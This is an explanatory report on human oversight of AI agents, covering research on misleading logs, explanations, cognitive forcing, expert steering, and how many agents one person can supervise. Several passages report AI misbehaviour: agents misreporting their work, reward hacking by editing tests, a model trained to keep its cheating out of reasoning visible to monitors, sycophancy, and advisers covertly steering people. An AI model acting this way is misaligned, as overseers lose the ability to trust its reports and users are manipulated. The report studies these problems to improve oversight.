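An agent can give a false account of its work without intending to deceive. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company use a web-browsing agent. In one attempt to order a pizza, the agent's log listed three items added to the cart. The participant read the log and believed it, although the cart contained only two.

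The participants had plenty of information, including the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. They found this information long and repetitive, and they missed small errors with large effects. In a task comparing the cost of annual passes and daily tickets to an aquarium, 10 of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong result.

In a second study with 12 people, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three ways of summarising an agent's work. People found the fewest errors when they were shown a flowchart of the process. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A sensible-looking process is weak evidence that the answer is right, because an agent can search the right website and still copy the wrong price.

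People found the most errors with a summary organised around the requirements of the task. The researchers used this kind of summary in a new interface, which also listed the assumptions the agent had made. In a third study, with 12 people, the interface helped them find errors faster, by about 0.65 standard deviations. Accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and people who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right, by about 0.85 standard deviations. Such small studies give only rough estimates, but higher confidence in missed errors without better accuracy is worrying, because a confident supervisor has little reason to look again.

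Fluent writing can have the same effect. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. It also describes experienced programmers who treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, though an agent can carry out a sound plan badly.

Research cited in the same paper found that flattering models endorsed users' actions more often than other people did when judging the same situations, and that users trusted these models more. A supervisor who asks an agent "This is the right customer, isn't it?" may therefore get agreement instead of a check. The supervisor can avoid suggesting an answer by asking which customer the message is for and then comparing the reply with the order.

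Agents may also leave failures out of their reports, or produce the right output in the wrong way. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* points to reward hacking, in which a system satisfies the measure of success without doing the intended work. A programming agent might make a failing test pass by changing the test. Its report that all tests pass would be true, and a supervisor who read only the report would have no reason to suspect a problem.

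Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives a supervisor another place to look for such shortcuts. Reading all of it is often impractical and may not help. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) cites a finding that long reasoning texts can impair people's performance and leave them with a poor sense of how well they are doing. Automatic monitors can read far more, but they too depend on whether the written reasoning includes what matters.

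Training can stop a model from mentioning misbehaviour in its reasoning without stopping the misbehaviour. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model during training when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to keep the intention out of its reasoning but often still cheated, so counting only the stated intentions would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

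The model need not have planned to hide anything. Training makes penalised text less likely, and a model can avoid the penalty either by not taking the shortcut or by not writing about it. Baker and colleagues advise against strong pressure of this kind on written reasoning. Their finding comes from programming tasks, but it is direct evidence that such pressure can remove signs of a shortcut from the reasoning while the model still takes it.

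Written reasoning can still be useful. When Baker and colleagues did not penalise the model's reasoning, a monitor with access to it caught far more cheating than one with access only to the model's actions and outputs. Suspicious reasoning is a good reason to investigate, but innocent-looking reasoning is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

### What developers ask of their models

Some developers publish rules for how their models should behave, including how candid to be with the people they work for. OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, which it revised several times in 2025. Anthropic's are in a constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. The table summarises the rules on three points that matter to a supervisor.

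| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Prefer no answer to a wrong one, and a hedged wrong answer to a confident wrong one | Express no more and no less confidence than the evidence supports |
| Failure | Admit serious mistakes and departures from instructions without being asked | Say when a task can't be done as specified, and do not pass off a worse result as a full effort |
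| Checkable work | Keep side effects small and tell the user about them | Be open about reasoning, and take active steps to keep fast work open to human oversight |

These rules describe the behavior the companies want, but training may achieve it only partly. Most leading models seldom decline to answer, which is a poor sign for how they handle uncertainty.

However, answering too readily does not by itself break the rules. The Model Spec also ranks a right answer above no answer, which is some reason for a model to answer even when it cannot separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A count of refusals does not distinguish hedged guesses from confident ones, and that difference matters under both sets of rules.

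Compliance with the rules on failure is harder to measure, because someone has to know about the failure from a source other than the agent. An organisation could create known failures by giving the agent 50 harmless test tasks that cannot succeed, such as updating a locked record, and counting how many of its summaries report the failure. If all 50 did, the true rate of unreported failure on such tasks would probably be below 6%. The test would reveal less about failures that the agent does not detect, such as a message delivered to the wrong customer without an error.

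## Explanations, and asking the supervisor to judge first

An agent that asks permission to email an invoice to Anna Berg can give a reason, such as that she placed an order in November. The supervisor can check the reason against the order, or just feel reassured by it. Experiments have found both reactions, and which one prevails seems to depend mostly on how much easier the reason makes checking.

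### Why a reason can make wrong advice more convincing

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations on tasks that people and an AI did about equally well. Online workers judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered law-school admission questions. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions. Everyone who had its help saw its recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. The explanation was a highlighted passage supporting the recommendation for a review, and a short written argument for an admission question.

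On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of the recommended answer. The explanation made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The pattern was similar on the law questions.

An argument for one answer gives the reader no reason to look for an argument against it. In a pilot test, explanations increased reliance on wrong recommendations less when they highlighted evidence for both answers. Bansal and colleagues therefore also tried showing both sides only when the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve.

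As with fuller displays, better average accuracy can hide an increase in missed harmful actions. Suppose that reasons lead the supervisor of the 500-action agent to approve two more of every 100 harmless actions and ten more of every 100 harmful ones. The supervisor would make fewer mistakes overall, with about ten fewer needless stops a day and one more missed harmful action every two days. But if a needless stop loses ten minutes and a missed harmful action loses 400, as assumed earlier, the reasons would save 99 minutes a day on needless stops and lose 200 to missed harmful actions.

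Newer research on language models has found similar effects. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) cites two studies from 2025. In one, by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, explanations again made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, while sources could improve calibration. In the other, a study of AI agents as everyday assistants by Gaole He and colleagues, plausible plans led people to trust the agent when they should not have.

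### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that earlier experiments had mostly used explanations that saved people no work. If checking an explanation takes as long as doing the task, many people will accept the AI's answer without checking it. An explanation should reduce over-reliance only when checking it is much easier than doing the task unaided.

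In five studies, 731 people solved mazes with the help of a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers equally often with and without an explanation. On harder mazes, explanations reduced over-reliance, especially when they were easy to follow. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a right one paid more. This suggests that over-reliance is partly a choice about effort, which designers can influence.

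Fok and Weld make the condition more precise in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). They argue that a useful explanation lets a person verify the answer, and compare this to mathematical problems whose solutions may take extremely long to find but are quick to check. A line drawn through a maze proves there is a way out. Highlighted words in a review show what influenced the AI, but they don't prove that the review is positive.

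An agent can give the supervisor either kind of explanation. "The name matches a recent order" describes how the agent chose the recipient. Showing the address on the order next to the address on the message lets the supervisor verify the choice. If this cut the check from one minute to ten seconds, the minimum catch rate that justifies a check under the checking rule would fall from 25% to about 4%. The order's address has to come from the database and not from the agent, as with the results on a status display.

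Some answers can't be proved quickly. A line drawn through a maze can show that there is a way out, but no single line can show that there isn't one. Similarly, an agent that proposes deleting a folder can show that a copy exists, but it can't easily show that nobody needs the original.

### Making people think before they accept

Designers can also make people think before they accept an answer. Researchers call such methods cognitive forcing functions. A supervisor checking the recipient of an invoice might meet any of these:

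- The supervisor names the right customer before seeing the agent's choice.
- The agent's choice appears after a delay, which gives the supervisor time to form a view.
- The agent's choice appears only if the supervisor asks for it.
- The supervisor first says what evidence would change their mind, such as a different address on the order.

The first method is meant to prevent anchoring, in which people's judgement shifts towards the first answer they see. The fourth should make it harder to explain away contrary evidence later.

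Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested the first three in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They analysed the answers of 199 online workers, who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, and some of these also saw a note when the AI was unsure. Others had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the suggestion and explanation. The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to remove.

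| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points, but on meals where the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than people without AI. Accuracy over all meals hardly changed, so cognitive forcing must have made people less accurate when the AI was right. The averages imply that this accuracy fell from about 72% to 67%. The three methods did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives little guidance on which to choose.

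People rated the forcing versions as more complex but not more difficult. They also liked and trusted them slightly less, but those differences were not statistically significant. Across all versions with AI help, people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. An organisation that chooses its approval software by user ratings might therefore end up with a version that lets more errors through.

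Buçinca and her colleagues also compared people with high and low need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys demanding thought. They conclude that forcing mostly benefited the high group, but the evidence for this difference is weaker than their conclusion suggests. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the high group's success on the whole task (removing the right ingredient and choosing the best replacement) from 2% to 11%. The low group's success rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. But the two groups improved about equally at choosing the ingredient to remove, from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group. The high group also disliked the forcing versions more.

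### Analysts whose agent took sides at random

The mazes and meals had right answers, but many professional decisions have several reasonable ones. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a common assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the important decisions. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) tested this assumption in a randomised trial with Claude Code, reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*

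Fifty people experienced in causal inference, the statistical study of what causes what, spent about an hour with the agent. They analysed data from an invented farming cooperative that offered its members an advisory service. They had to estimate how much the service raised productivity and recommend whether to extend it to every farm or end it. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3–4%. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reproduces the five decisions the analysts faced, each with two defensible options.

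| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield relative to operating costs |
| Method of comparison | Compare productivity levels, adjusting for other differences | Compare changes over time |
| Farms covered | All members | Only farms using the service |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count by how much they produce |
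| Recommendation | Extend the service | End it |

For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option, leave the data unaltered and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, no analyst suspected that someone had set the agent's position in advance.

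On the first four decisions, analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They chose an option 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it. This implies that in at least about 72% of cases, the analyst would have chosen differently if the coin had landed the other way.

The agent influenced analysts partly by giving its view first. In 77% of the decisions, it did so before the analyst had taken a position, and in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent favoured the other one, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed with them. Research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI made no reliable difference, according to a report on the Chinese news site Ifeng, *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026).

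The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, but only 15% mentioned the agent when they justified them, while 77% repeated at least one of its arguments, sometimes almost word for word. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. A manager who read only these justifications would have had little sign of how much the agent had influenced the analysis.

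The agent had a weaker direct effect on the final recommendation. Its leaning on that decision raised the chance of the matching recommendation by 17 percentage points, but this was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.069), and the data are roughly compatible with anything from no effect to a 35-point increase. However, the earlier choices affected the productivity estimate behind the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's leanings on the first four decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right for 61%. Someone who thinks hard only about the final decision may therefore find that earlier choices have largely determined it.

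Working with the agent also had large benefits. Ifeng reports that 55% of analyses done without it had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 to 65 minutes. This comparison is weaker evidence than the coin-flip result unless the analysts who worked without the agent were also chosen at random. Still, it suggests that telling analysts to avoid the agent could remove a hidden influence but cause many more plain mistakes.

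The trial had only 50 participants and one task with invented data. The analysts knew the statistical methods but not farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' professional experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had begun. The late registration matters little for the main result, because it would be hard to produce a 72-point effect by choosing among analyses, but it is a reason for more caution about the smaller effects.

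The agent also had instructions to take a side, unlike an ordinary agent. However, an agent without those instructions chose the same five options in 91% of test runs. So ordinary agents have leanings too, though they may not argue for them as persistently.

### Over-reliance without a right answer

Researchers usually define over-reliance as accepting wrong advice, so the term has no clear meaning when both options are defensible. An analyst with no strong view on how to weight farms loses nothing obvious by following the agent, and may have found its argument convincing. Since the coin flips had nothing to do with farming, the 86% figure shows that the agent influenced most of the choices, but not that the analysts followed it too often.

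This influence can cause harm even if no single choice is a mistake. Organisations often treat an expert's signature as evidence of independent judgement. If three analysts at different firms use the same agent and recommend the same policy, their agreement may look like three opinions when it is closer to one.

When one option is clearly worse, the usual definition works again. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people took advice on money or emotional problems. Some of the AI advisers had a hidden aim to promote an inferior option, and they raised the odds that people would prefer it roughly five- to eightfold. In the financial scenarios, 87% of people still called one version of these advisers helpful, and 79% said the same of another version that also used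 known persuasion tactics. Whether people feel helped by an agent is therefore a poor check on its influence.

Herdağdelen and colleagues propose that agents give the strongest argument for each option, or ask for the person's view before offering their own. They also want software to point out judgement calls as they arise, and organisations to set aside time for decisions that need independent judgement. Their trial did not test these proposals. The meal experiment gives some support for asking first, but the 60% switching rate suggests that people may still abandon a view they stated in advance after arguing with the agent. A written record of the original view would at least show that the analyst had changed their mind.

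Before signing an analysis, Turner, a data scientist, wants to know how its conclusion would change if the agent had chosen differently. The first four decisions allow only 16 combinations, so an agent could run them all. If 15 led to the same recommendation, the agent's preferences would hardly matter. If the results split evenly, Turner would know that the recommendation depended on judgement.

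### Planning with a coding agent

By reviewing an agent's plan, programmers can question its choices before it acts. However, of ten software practitioners whom Felder and colleagues interviewed, six skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or went straight past them, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. One said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

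Felder and colleagues built Waypoint to make this review easier. The agent's plan lists its assumptions with the evidence for each, its main decisions with the alternatives it rejected, and tests that the finished work must pass. The programmer can reject an assumption, comment on a line or add a test, and the agent revises the plan. Waypoint treats assumptions as accepted unless the programmer objects, because asking the programmer to confirm each one might encourage more automatic approval.

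Sixteen developers each planned two new features for an existing bookmark manager, one with Waypoint and one with the ordinary planning mode of Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The agents then carried out all 32 plans without further help.

| | Ordinary planning | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing and revising the plan | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Requests and comments on required behaviour | 7 | 15 |
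| Requests for tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Sense of control, out of five | 3.25 | 4.13 |
| Willingness to let the agent proceed, out of five | 3.38 | 3.88 |
| Developers' accepted requests that the agent followed | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |
| Average time for the agent to do the work | 15.0 minutes | 21.7 minutes |

Waypoint seems to have directed the developers' attention to more important matters. They also trusted it more and were more willing to let the agent proceed, but they did no better on a short quiz about the code and the plan. As with explanations, a clearer presentation may have raised their confidence more than their understanding.

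Agents followed more of the developers' requests with Waypoint than after ordinary planning, but it is hard to tell how much of this came from its effect on the review and how much from its effect on the work that followed. After ordinary planning, agents did not follow seven requests, six of which concerned tests, final checks or working in small steps. Waypoint also told the agent to run its checks and record the evidence, which could have helped it follow such requests regardless of what the developer had noticed.

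All 32 implementations passed every test of the required behaviour, and so did 16 that the agents produced without a plan. The tests did not cover everything, since one implementation passed although the agent had left out the planned web and mobile changes. Reviewing a plan can therefore still show someone what to check afterwards. But the study provides no evidence that the longer review prevented harmful mistakes, and it had only two tasks, in code that was new to the developers.

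### Where the extra effort pays

Suppose cognitive forcing changed the decisions of the person supervising the 500-action agent as much as it changed people's meal choices. The supervisor would let through 16 fewer of every 100 harmful actions and stop 5 more of every 100 harmless ones. If each decision also took 30 seconds longer, the average daily effect would be as follows.

| Minutes a day | All 500 actions | The 100 messages only |
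|---|---|---|
| Repair time saved | 320 | 256 |
| Lost to extra needless stops | 248 | 48 |
| Lost to the delay | 250 | 50 |
| Net result | 178 lost | 158 gained |

The supervisor would lose about three hours by thinking first about every action, but would gain more than two and a half hours by doing so only for messages, which include four of the five harmful actions. These figures are only illustrative, since choosing food is very different from checking addresses. Forcing the supervisor to think first delays every action it is applied to but helps only with the harmful ones, so it is most useful when someone can tell in advance which kinds of action are risky.

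People already seem to prefer this selectivity. Some of the practitioners Felder and colleagues interviewed skipped planning for small changes, and 14 of the 16 developers in the experiment said Waypoint made them more confident about large or risky ones. If software makes people stop and think about trivial actions, they may turn those prompts off, as many Claude Code users have done with approval requests.

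Expertise also affects how people supervise an agent. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used the same agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often gave up some progress to break the task into parts and examine the agent's work. Less experienced people may need more prompting to do this, but prompting can't give them knowledge they lack.

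Yang and Ma (2026), in *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration*, propose adding warnings and other help only in fields where the user is not an expert. In their test, a model given a computing expert's profile intervened on one of 30 computing questions and on all 30 medical and legal ones. This shows that a model can follow such a profile, but Yang and Ma did not test whether people then made better decisions.

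The timing of a question also affects how much work the answer can create. At the start, an analyst can take a minute to say how to measure productivity, before any work depends on the answer. After an hour with the agent, switching to a different measure could mean redoing the analysis, which gives the analyst a reason to keep the agent's choice.

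## How many systems one person can supervise

A person who supervises several systems cannot watch the others while reading one system's plan, checking an address for it or answering its alarm. The number they can manage depends on how long each system can run alone and how much attention it then needs.

### Neglect time and interaction time

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, the length of time it can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to bring its performance back up.

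One full cycle lasts for the neglect time (NT) plus the interaction time (IT), and the robot occupies the person for IT of it. Its share of the person's time is therefore IT / (NT + IT), and the number of such shares that fit into all of the person's time is

number of systems = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

If a system runs alone for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention, it takes up a fifth of the supervisor's time, so one person could supervise five such systems. While the supervisor deals with one, the other four run unattended.

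A longer neglect time is not always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that an engineer can lengthen it just by slowing the robot down. A robot may also run unattended for longer only because someone spent more time writing its instructions, and the extra interaction time can cancel the gain.

Trust complicates the measurement because the formula requires the true neglect time, while supervisors act on their estimate of it. People who distrust a robot step in sooner, which makes its neglect time look shorter than it is. People who trust an AI agent too much leave it alone after its work has stopped being acceptable.

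### Time lost to waiting

The formula also assumes that the supervisor turns to each system the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time a system spends waiting (WT), either because the supervisor is busy with another one or because the supervisor has not noticed the problem:

number of systems = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

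If each interaction in the example also involves three minutes of waiting, the number of systems one person can supervise falls from five to 3.5 (20 / 8 + 1). A supervisor who turns to a system must also recall what it was doing. Cummings and Mitchell count this reorientation as part of interaction time, but could not measure it separately.

They tested the correction with 12 people, most of whom had military or flying experience. Each supervised four simulated armed drones in two half-hour sessions, using one of four versions of the planning software. The most automated version armed and fired the drones' weapons itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

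In the busier session, allowing for waiting cut the estimated capacity by 36% with the most automated software and by up to 67% with other versions. Most of the loss came from waits that occurred because operators had not noticed a problem. These waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for drones waiting in a queue. Operators struggled most with a version that predicted busy periods and recommended schedule changes, because they became absorbed in improving the schedule and lost track of the drones.

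Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. The formula also counts some of the operator's time twice, because it adds queue time to interaction time, and the operator is working on one drone while another waits in the queue. This matters less here because unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting, but it could make the estimate too low for a supervisor who notices every problem but is busy.

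### How busy a supervisor should be

Utilisation is the share of working time in which the supervisor is busy. The basic formula gives the number of systems that would bring it to 100%. For example, five systems would do so if each needed five minutes of the supervisor's time in every 25. In practice, requests arrive unevenly, and when several come at once, a supervisor with no spare time never catches up.

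Queueing theory shows how quickly the delay grows. Suppose requests arrive at random, and the time each one takes also varies at random (following what statisticians call an exponential distribution). For a utilisation of *u*, the average wait before the supervisor starts on a request is

average wait = average handling time × *u* / (1 − *u*)

At 50% utilisation, a request waits as long as one request takes to handle. At 70% it waits 2.3 times as long, at 90% nine times and at 95% nineteen times. At 100% the queue grows without limit.

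Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse above 70% utilisation. In an experiment with 74 people, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings found that vehicles waited longer for attention when operators were busier (*Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*). The 70% figure is best read as a rule of thumb, since nothing in the queueing formula changes suddenly at that point.

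Having too little to do may also hurt performance, but the evidence is weaker. In *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010), people supervised several unmanned vehicles on a long simulated mission with little work. They spent most of the time distracted, and their attention to the task declined over the hours. They also kept themselves busy for much longer than the mission required. Yet they performed better in some respects and worse in others than people in an earlier study who had a moderate workload.

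In Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025), experienced drivers watched between three and nine simulated self-driving cars and decided when a standby driver should step in. They did best with about five cars, held steady up to seven and did considerably worse with nine. With three, some called for the standby driver too often.

The university concludes that one person can safely monitor up to five cars, but the drivers took 13 seconds on average to respond. A car at 30 miles an hour travels about 175 metres in that time. Such supervision might help a car that is stuck or cannot determine how to proceed, but it would usually be too slow to prevent a collision.

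### Why the limits differ so much

The results in the table vary widely. The table draws on two reviews, *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) and *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010).

| What the person had to do | Number of systems | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Manage drones' routes and sensors | 2 | Possible if the automation is reliable |
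| Inspect sites with ground robots | 2, 4 or 8 | More inspections with four than with two, but no further gain with eight |
| Search for victims by setting robots' routes and moving their cameras | 4, 8 or 12 | Most victims found with eight |
| Redirect missiles that fly themselves | Up to 12 or 16 | Manageable, though the reviews give different limits |
| Authorise drones to release weapons | 13 | Overloaded, according to a computer model |

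People can manage more systems when each one needs less from them, but the surroundings also matter. Olsen and Wood tested the capacity formula in *Fan-out* with experiments in which people had 18 robots available for a search. With the most autonomous type, people could run about nine robots in open surroundings but only five in cluttered ones.

Systems can also wait longer when one person supervises more of them. When the number of inspection robots rose from two to four, the average time a robot waited for its inspection more than doubled. In *Human–Robot Interaction Literature Review*, Bray-Miners, Ste-Croix and Morton (2012) found that supervising more vehicles generally raised workload and lowered situation awareness, but had an inconsistent effect on performance. An organisation that measures only output may therefore not notice a decline in its supervisors' situation awareness.

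In an experiment with four, six or eight drones, the number of targets affected people's sense of workload more than the number of drones did. The number of decisions is probably a better guide to workload than the number of machines. An AI agent that writes to customers all day could take more supervision than three that only sort files.

### Supervising several 500-action agents

Reading all 500 of one agent's actions at a minute each would take 104% of an eight-hour day, so the supervisor has to rely on alarms. With the low threshold described earlier, each agent raises an average of 29.25 alarms a day. Suppose each alarm takes three minutes to check because the supervisor looks up the order or record behind it. The waits in the table come from the queueing formula.

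| Agents | Alarms a day | Share of the day spent on alarms | Average wait for an answer | Harmful actions a day with no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 18% | 0.7 minutes | 0.5 |
| 2 | 59 | 37% | 1.7 minutes | 1 |
| 3 | 88 | 55% | 3.6 minutes | 1.5 |
| 4 | 117 | 73% | 8.2 minutes | 2 |
| 5 | 146 | 91% | 32 minutes | 2.5 |

By the 70% rule, one person could supervise three agents, and four would be slightly too many. Even three is optimistic.

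The calculated waits apply to alarms that arrive independently. If someone imports a badly formatted customer list, all the agents that use it may raise alarms within minutes. The queue would then be much longer than average just when the alarms are most likely to be correct.

Switching between agents also takes time. If the supervisor needs an extra minute per alarm to recall what the agent was doing, three agents take 73% of the day and four take 98%.

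The largest omission is the time spent repairing harm that sets off no alarm. If each such harmful action takes 400 minutes to repair, as assumed earlier, and the supervisor does the repairs, each agent takes up another 42% of the supervisor's day. One agent then occupies the supervisor for 60% of the day, and two would need 120%. This estimate still leaves out harmful actions that the supervisor checks and wrongly approves. An organisation that counts only the time spent on alarms could easily assign three times as many agents as its staff can handle.

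### Remote staff for driverless taxis

Driverless taxi companies report much higher ratios. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistance staff are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per person. Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles, but Human Progress reports that they have since loosened this rule.

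Waymo's staff answer specific questions sent by a car's driving system, which can use or reject their advice. They do not continuously monitor any vehicle, so Waymo's ratio does not mean that one person can watch 43 cars. The drivers in the Coventry study had to notice problems themselves, whereas Waymo's cars are supposed to detect when they need help. As long as the cars do request help, this removes most of the waiting that Cummings and Mitchell measured.

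The ratio of vehicles to staff also depends on what the staff are allowed to do. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only Waymo's US-based Event Response Team can move a stopped vehicle. Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. A remotely driven car has a neglect time close to zero, so by the capacity formula its driver can handle only that car.

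None of the seven companies would tell Markey's office how often their staff intervene, so outsiders cannot calculate how busy the staff are. However, Waymo's published figures do put an upper limit on the average staff time per ride. With 70 people on duty at all times, the staff work 11,760 hours a week, and the cars give more than 400,000 rides a week. That is an average of less than 1.8 minutes of staff time per ride, including any time spent waiting for requests.

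A slow answer is also less dangerous if the vehicle can wait safely. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that a truck will make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if its request goes unanswered. Its remote staff work 12-hour shifts, which is a long time to stay ready, but they take breaks away from their workstations and company policy limits the use of personal devices at work.

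Remote staff can introduce errors too. The NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker, although the companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Someone who joins a drive only when the car requests help has not seen what led up to the request, but Markey's report does not establish whether this contributed to the mistake.

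When supervisors aren't assigned to particular cars, whoever is free can take the next request. This could also help people who supervise AI agents. If four supervisors each had four of the 500-action agents, alarms would wait 8.2 minutes on average. If they shared all 16 agents through a single queue, the wait would fall to about 1.3 minutes. But each supervisor would know less about what any one agent had been doing. If this added a minute to every check, the average wait would eventually grow to about 38 minutes. Sharing works best when a request contains everything the supervisor needs to answer it.

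### Running several AI agents at once

Some programmers already supervise several agents at once. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, who usually runs three or four Claude Code sessions in parallel and checks in when necessary. In these sessions, an automatic check replaces approval requests. Zhou has also left an agent running from 10 p.m. until 5 a.m. and found three sets of proposed code changes in the morning.

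Anthropic, which published the interviews, reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than under its previous default. With 20 minutes of neglect time and five minutes of interaction time per agent, a supervisor could manage five agents. If neglect time had also grown ninefold, the same supervisor could now manage 37. But neglect time lasts only while the work stays acceptable, and an agent that does not interrupt may still be doing unacceptable work. For example, the automatic check may well allow a safe action that takes the project in the wrong direction.

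Longer runs can also postpone the supervisor's work instead of reducing it. Someone still has to review the code an agent wrote overnight, and that review counts as interaction time. If 20 agents each produced three sets of changes by morning, the supervisor would have 60 to review.

The engineers Vorwerck interviewed supervise some actions more closely than others. Zhou reviews an agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. Evan Magnussen at Garner Health has set the automatic check not to approve messages to other people, and Chad Kunsman at Gusto verifies each step by hand when an agent works on live infrastructure. This fits the checking rule, since these actions are hard to undo. But the interviews promote Anthropic's product and do not report how many harmful actions the engineers missed, so they do not show how many agents one person can supervise safely.

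In an experiment that Chen and colleagues reviewed in 2010, people supervised one, two or four ground robots. Limited attention hurt their performance most when they had to notice that a robot was working correctly but doing something unsuitable for the situation, such as following a poor route. The robot could not recognise this itself. Similarly, an agent that sends a well-written invoice to the wrong person with the same name will not ask for help, because it does not recognise the mistake.

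### When a system should interrupt

A supervisor with several systems will often be busy when one of them needs attention. Chen and colleagues report that people respond more slowly and make more errors just after switching tasks, though a cue or time to prepare may reduce both effects. In one experiment, instant messages drew people away from supervising simulated missiles and left them less aware of the situation when they returned.

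An alert can also make people miss a change elsewhere. Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had people watch video from a drone and a ground vehicle and report when a target's icon moved on a map. People missed most of these changes, especially when the icon moved just as the ground vehicle stopped and its status bar flashed. If several agents' alerts can flash at once, each alert makes the others easier to miss.

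Interruptions are most disruptive while a person is forming a plan or judging a result. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend interrupting only in an emergency or at a quiet moment, such as between judging one result and starting the next plan. Alerts should also show what has changed and how important it is.

These findings suggest that an AI agent should interrupt its supervisor immediately only if waiting for the next pause would do more harm than the interruption. As calculated earlier, letting through an action flagged at the low threshold loses about 60 minutes on average. That easily justifies an interruption if the agent would otherwise send the message, but if it can hold the message, waiting causes only a short delay and the alarm can join the queue. An agent that discovers it has been writing to the wrong customers all morning should stop sending and interrupt, since someone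 may have to warn those customers. Alarms with a common cause, such as the badly formatted customer list, should reach the supervisor as a single alarm.

Designers sometimes let a system act without waiting for approval unless the supervisor vetoes the action within a limited time. This saves work, but operators of the simulated armed drones wrongly destroyed more targets with the veto version than with less automated ones. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues recount that during the Iraq war, crews of the U.S. Army's Patriot missile system had about 15 seconds to veto an engagement. The crews had confusing displays and too little training, and the system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people.

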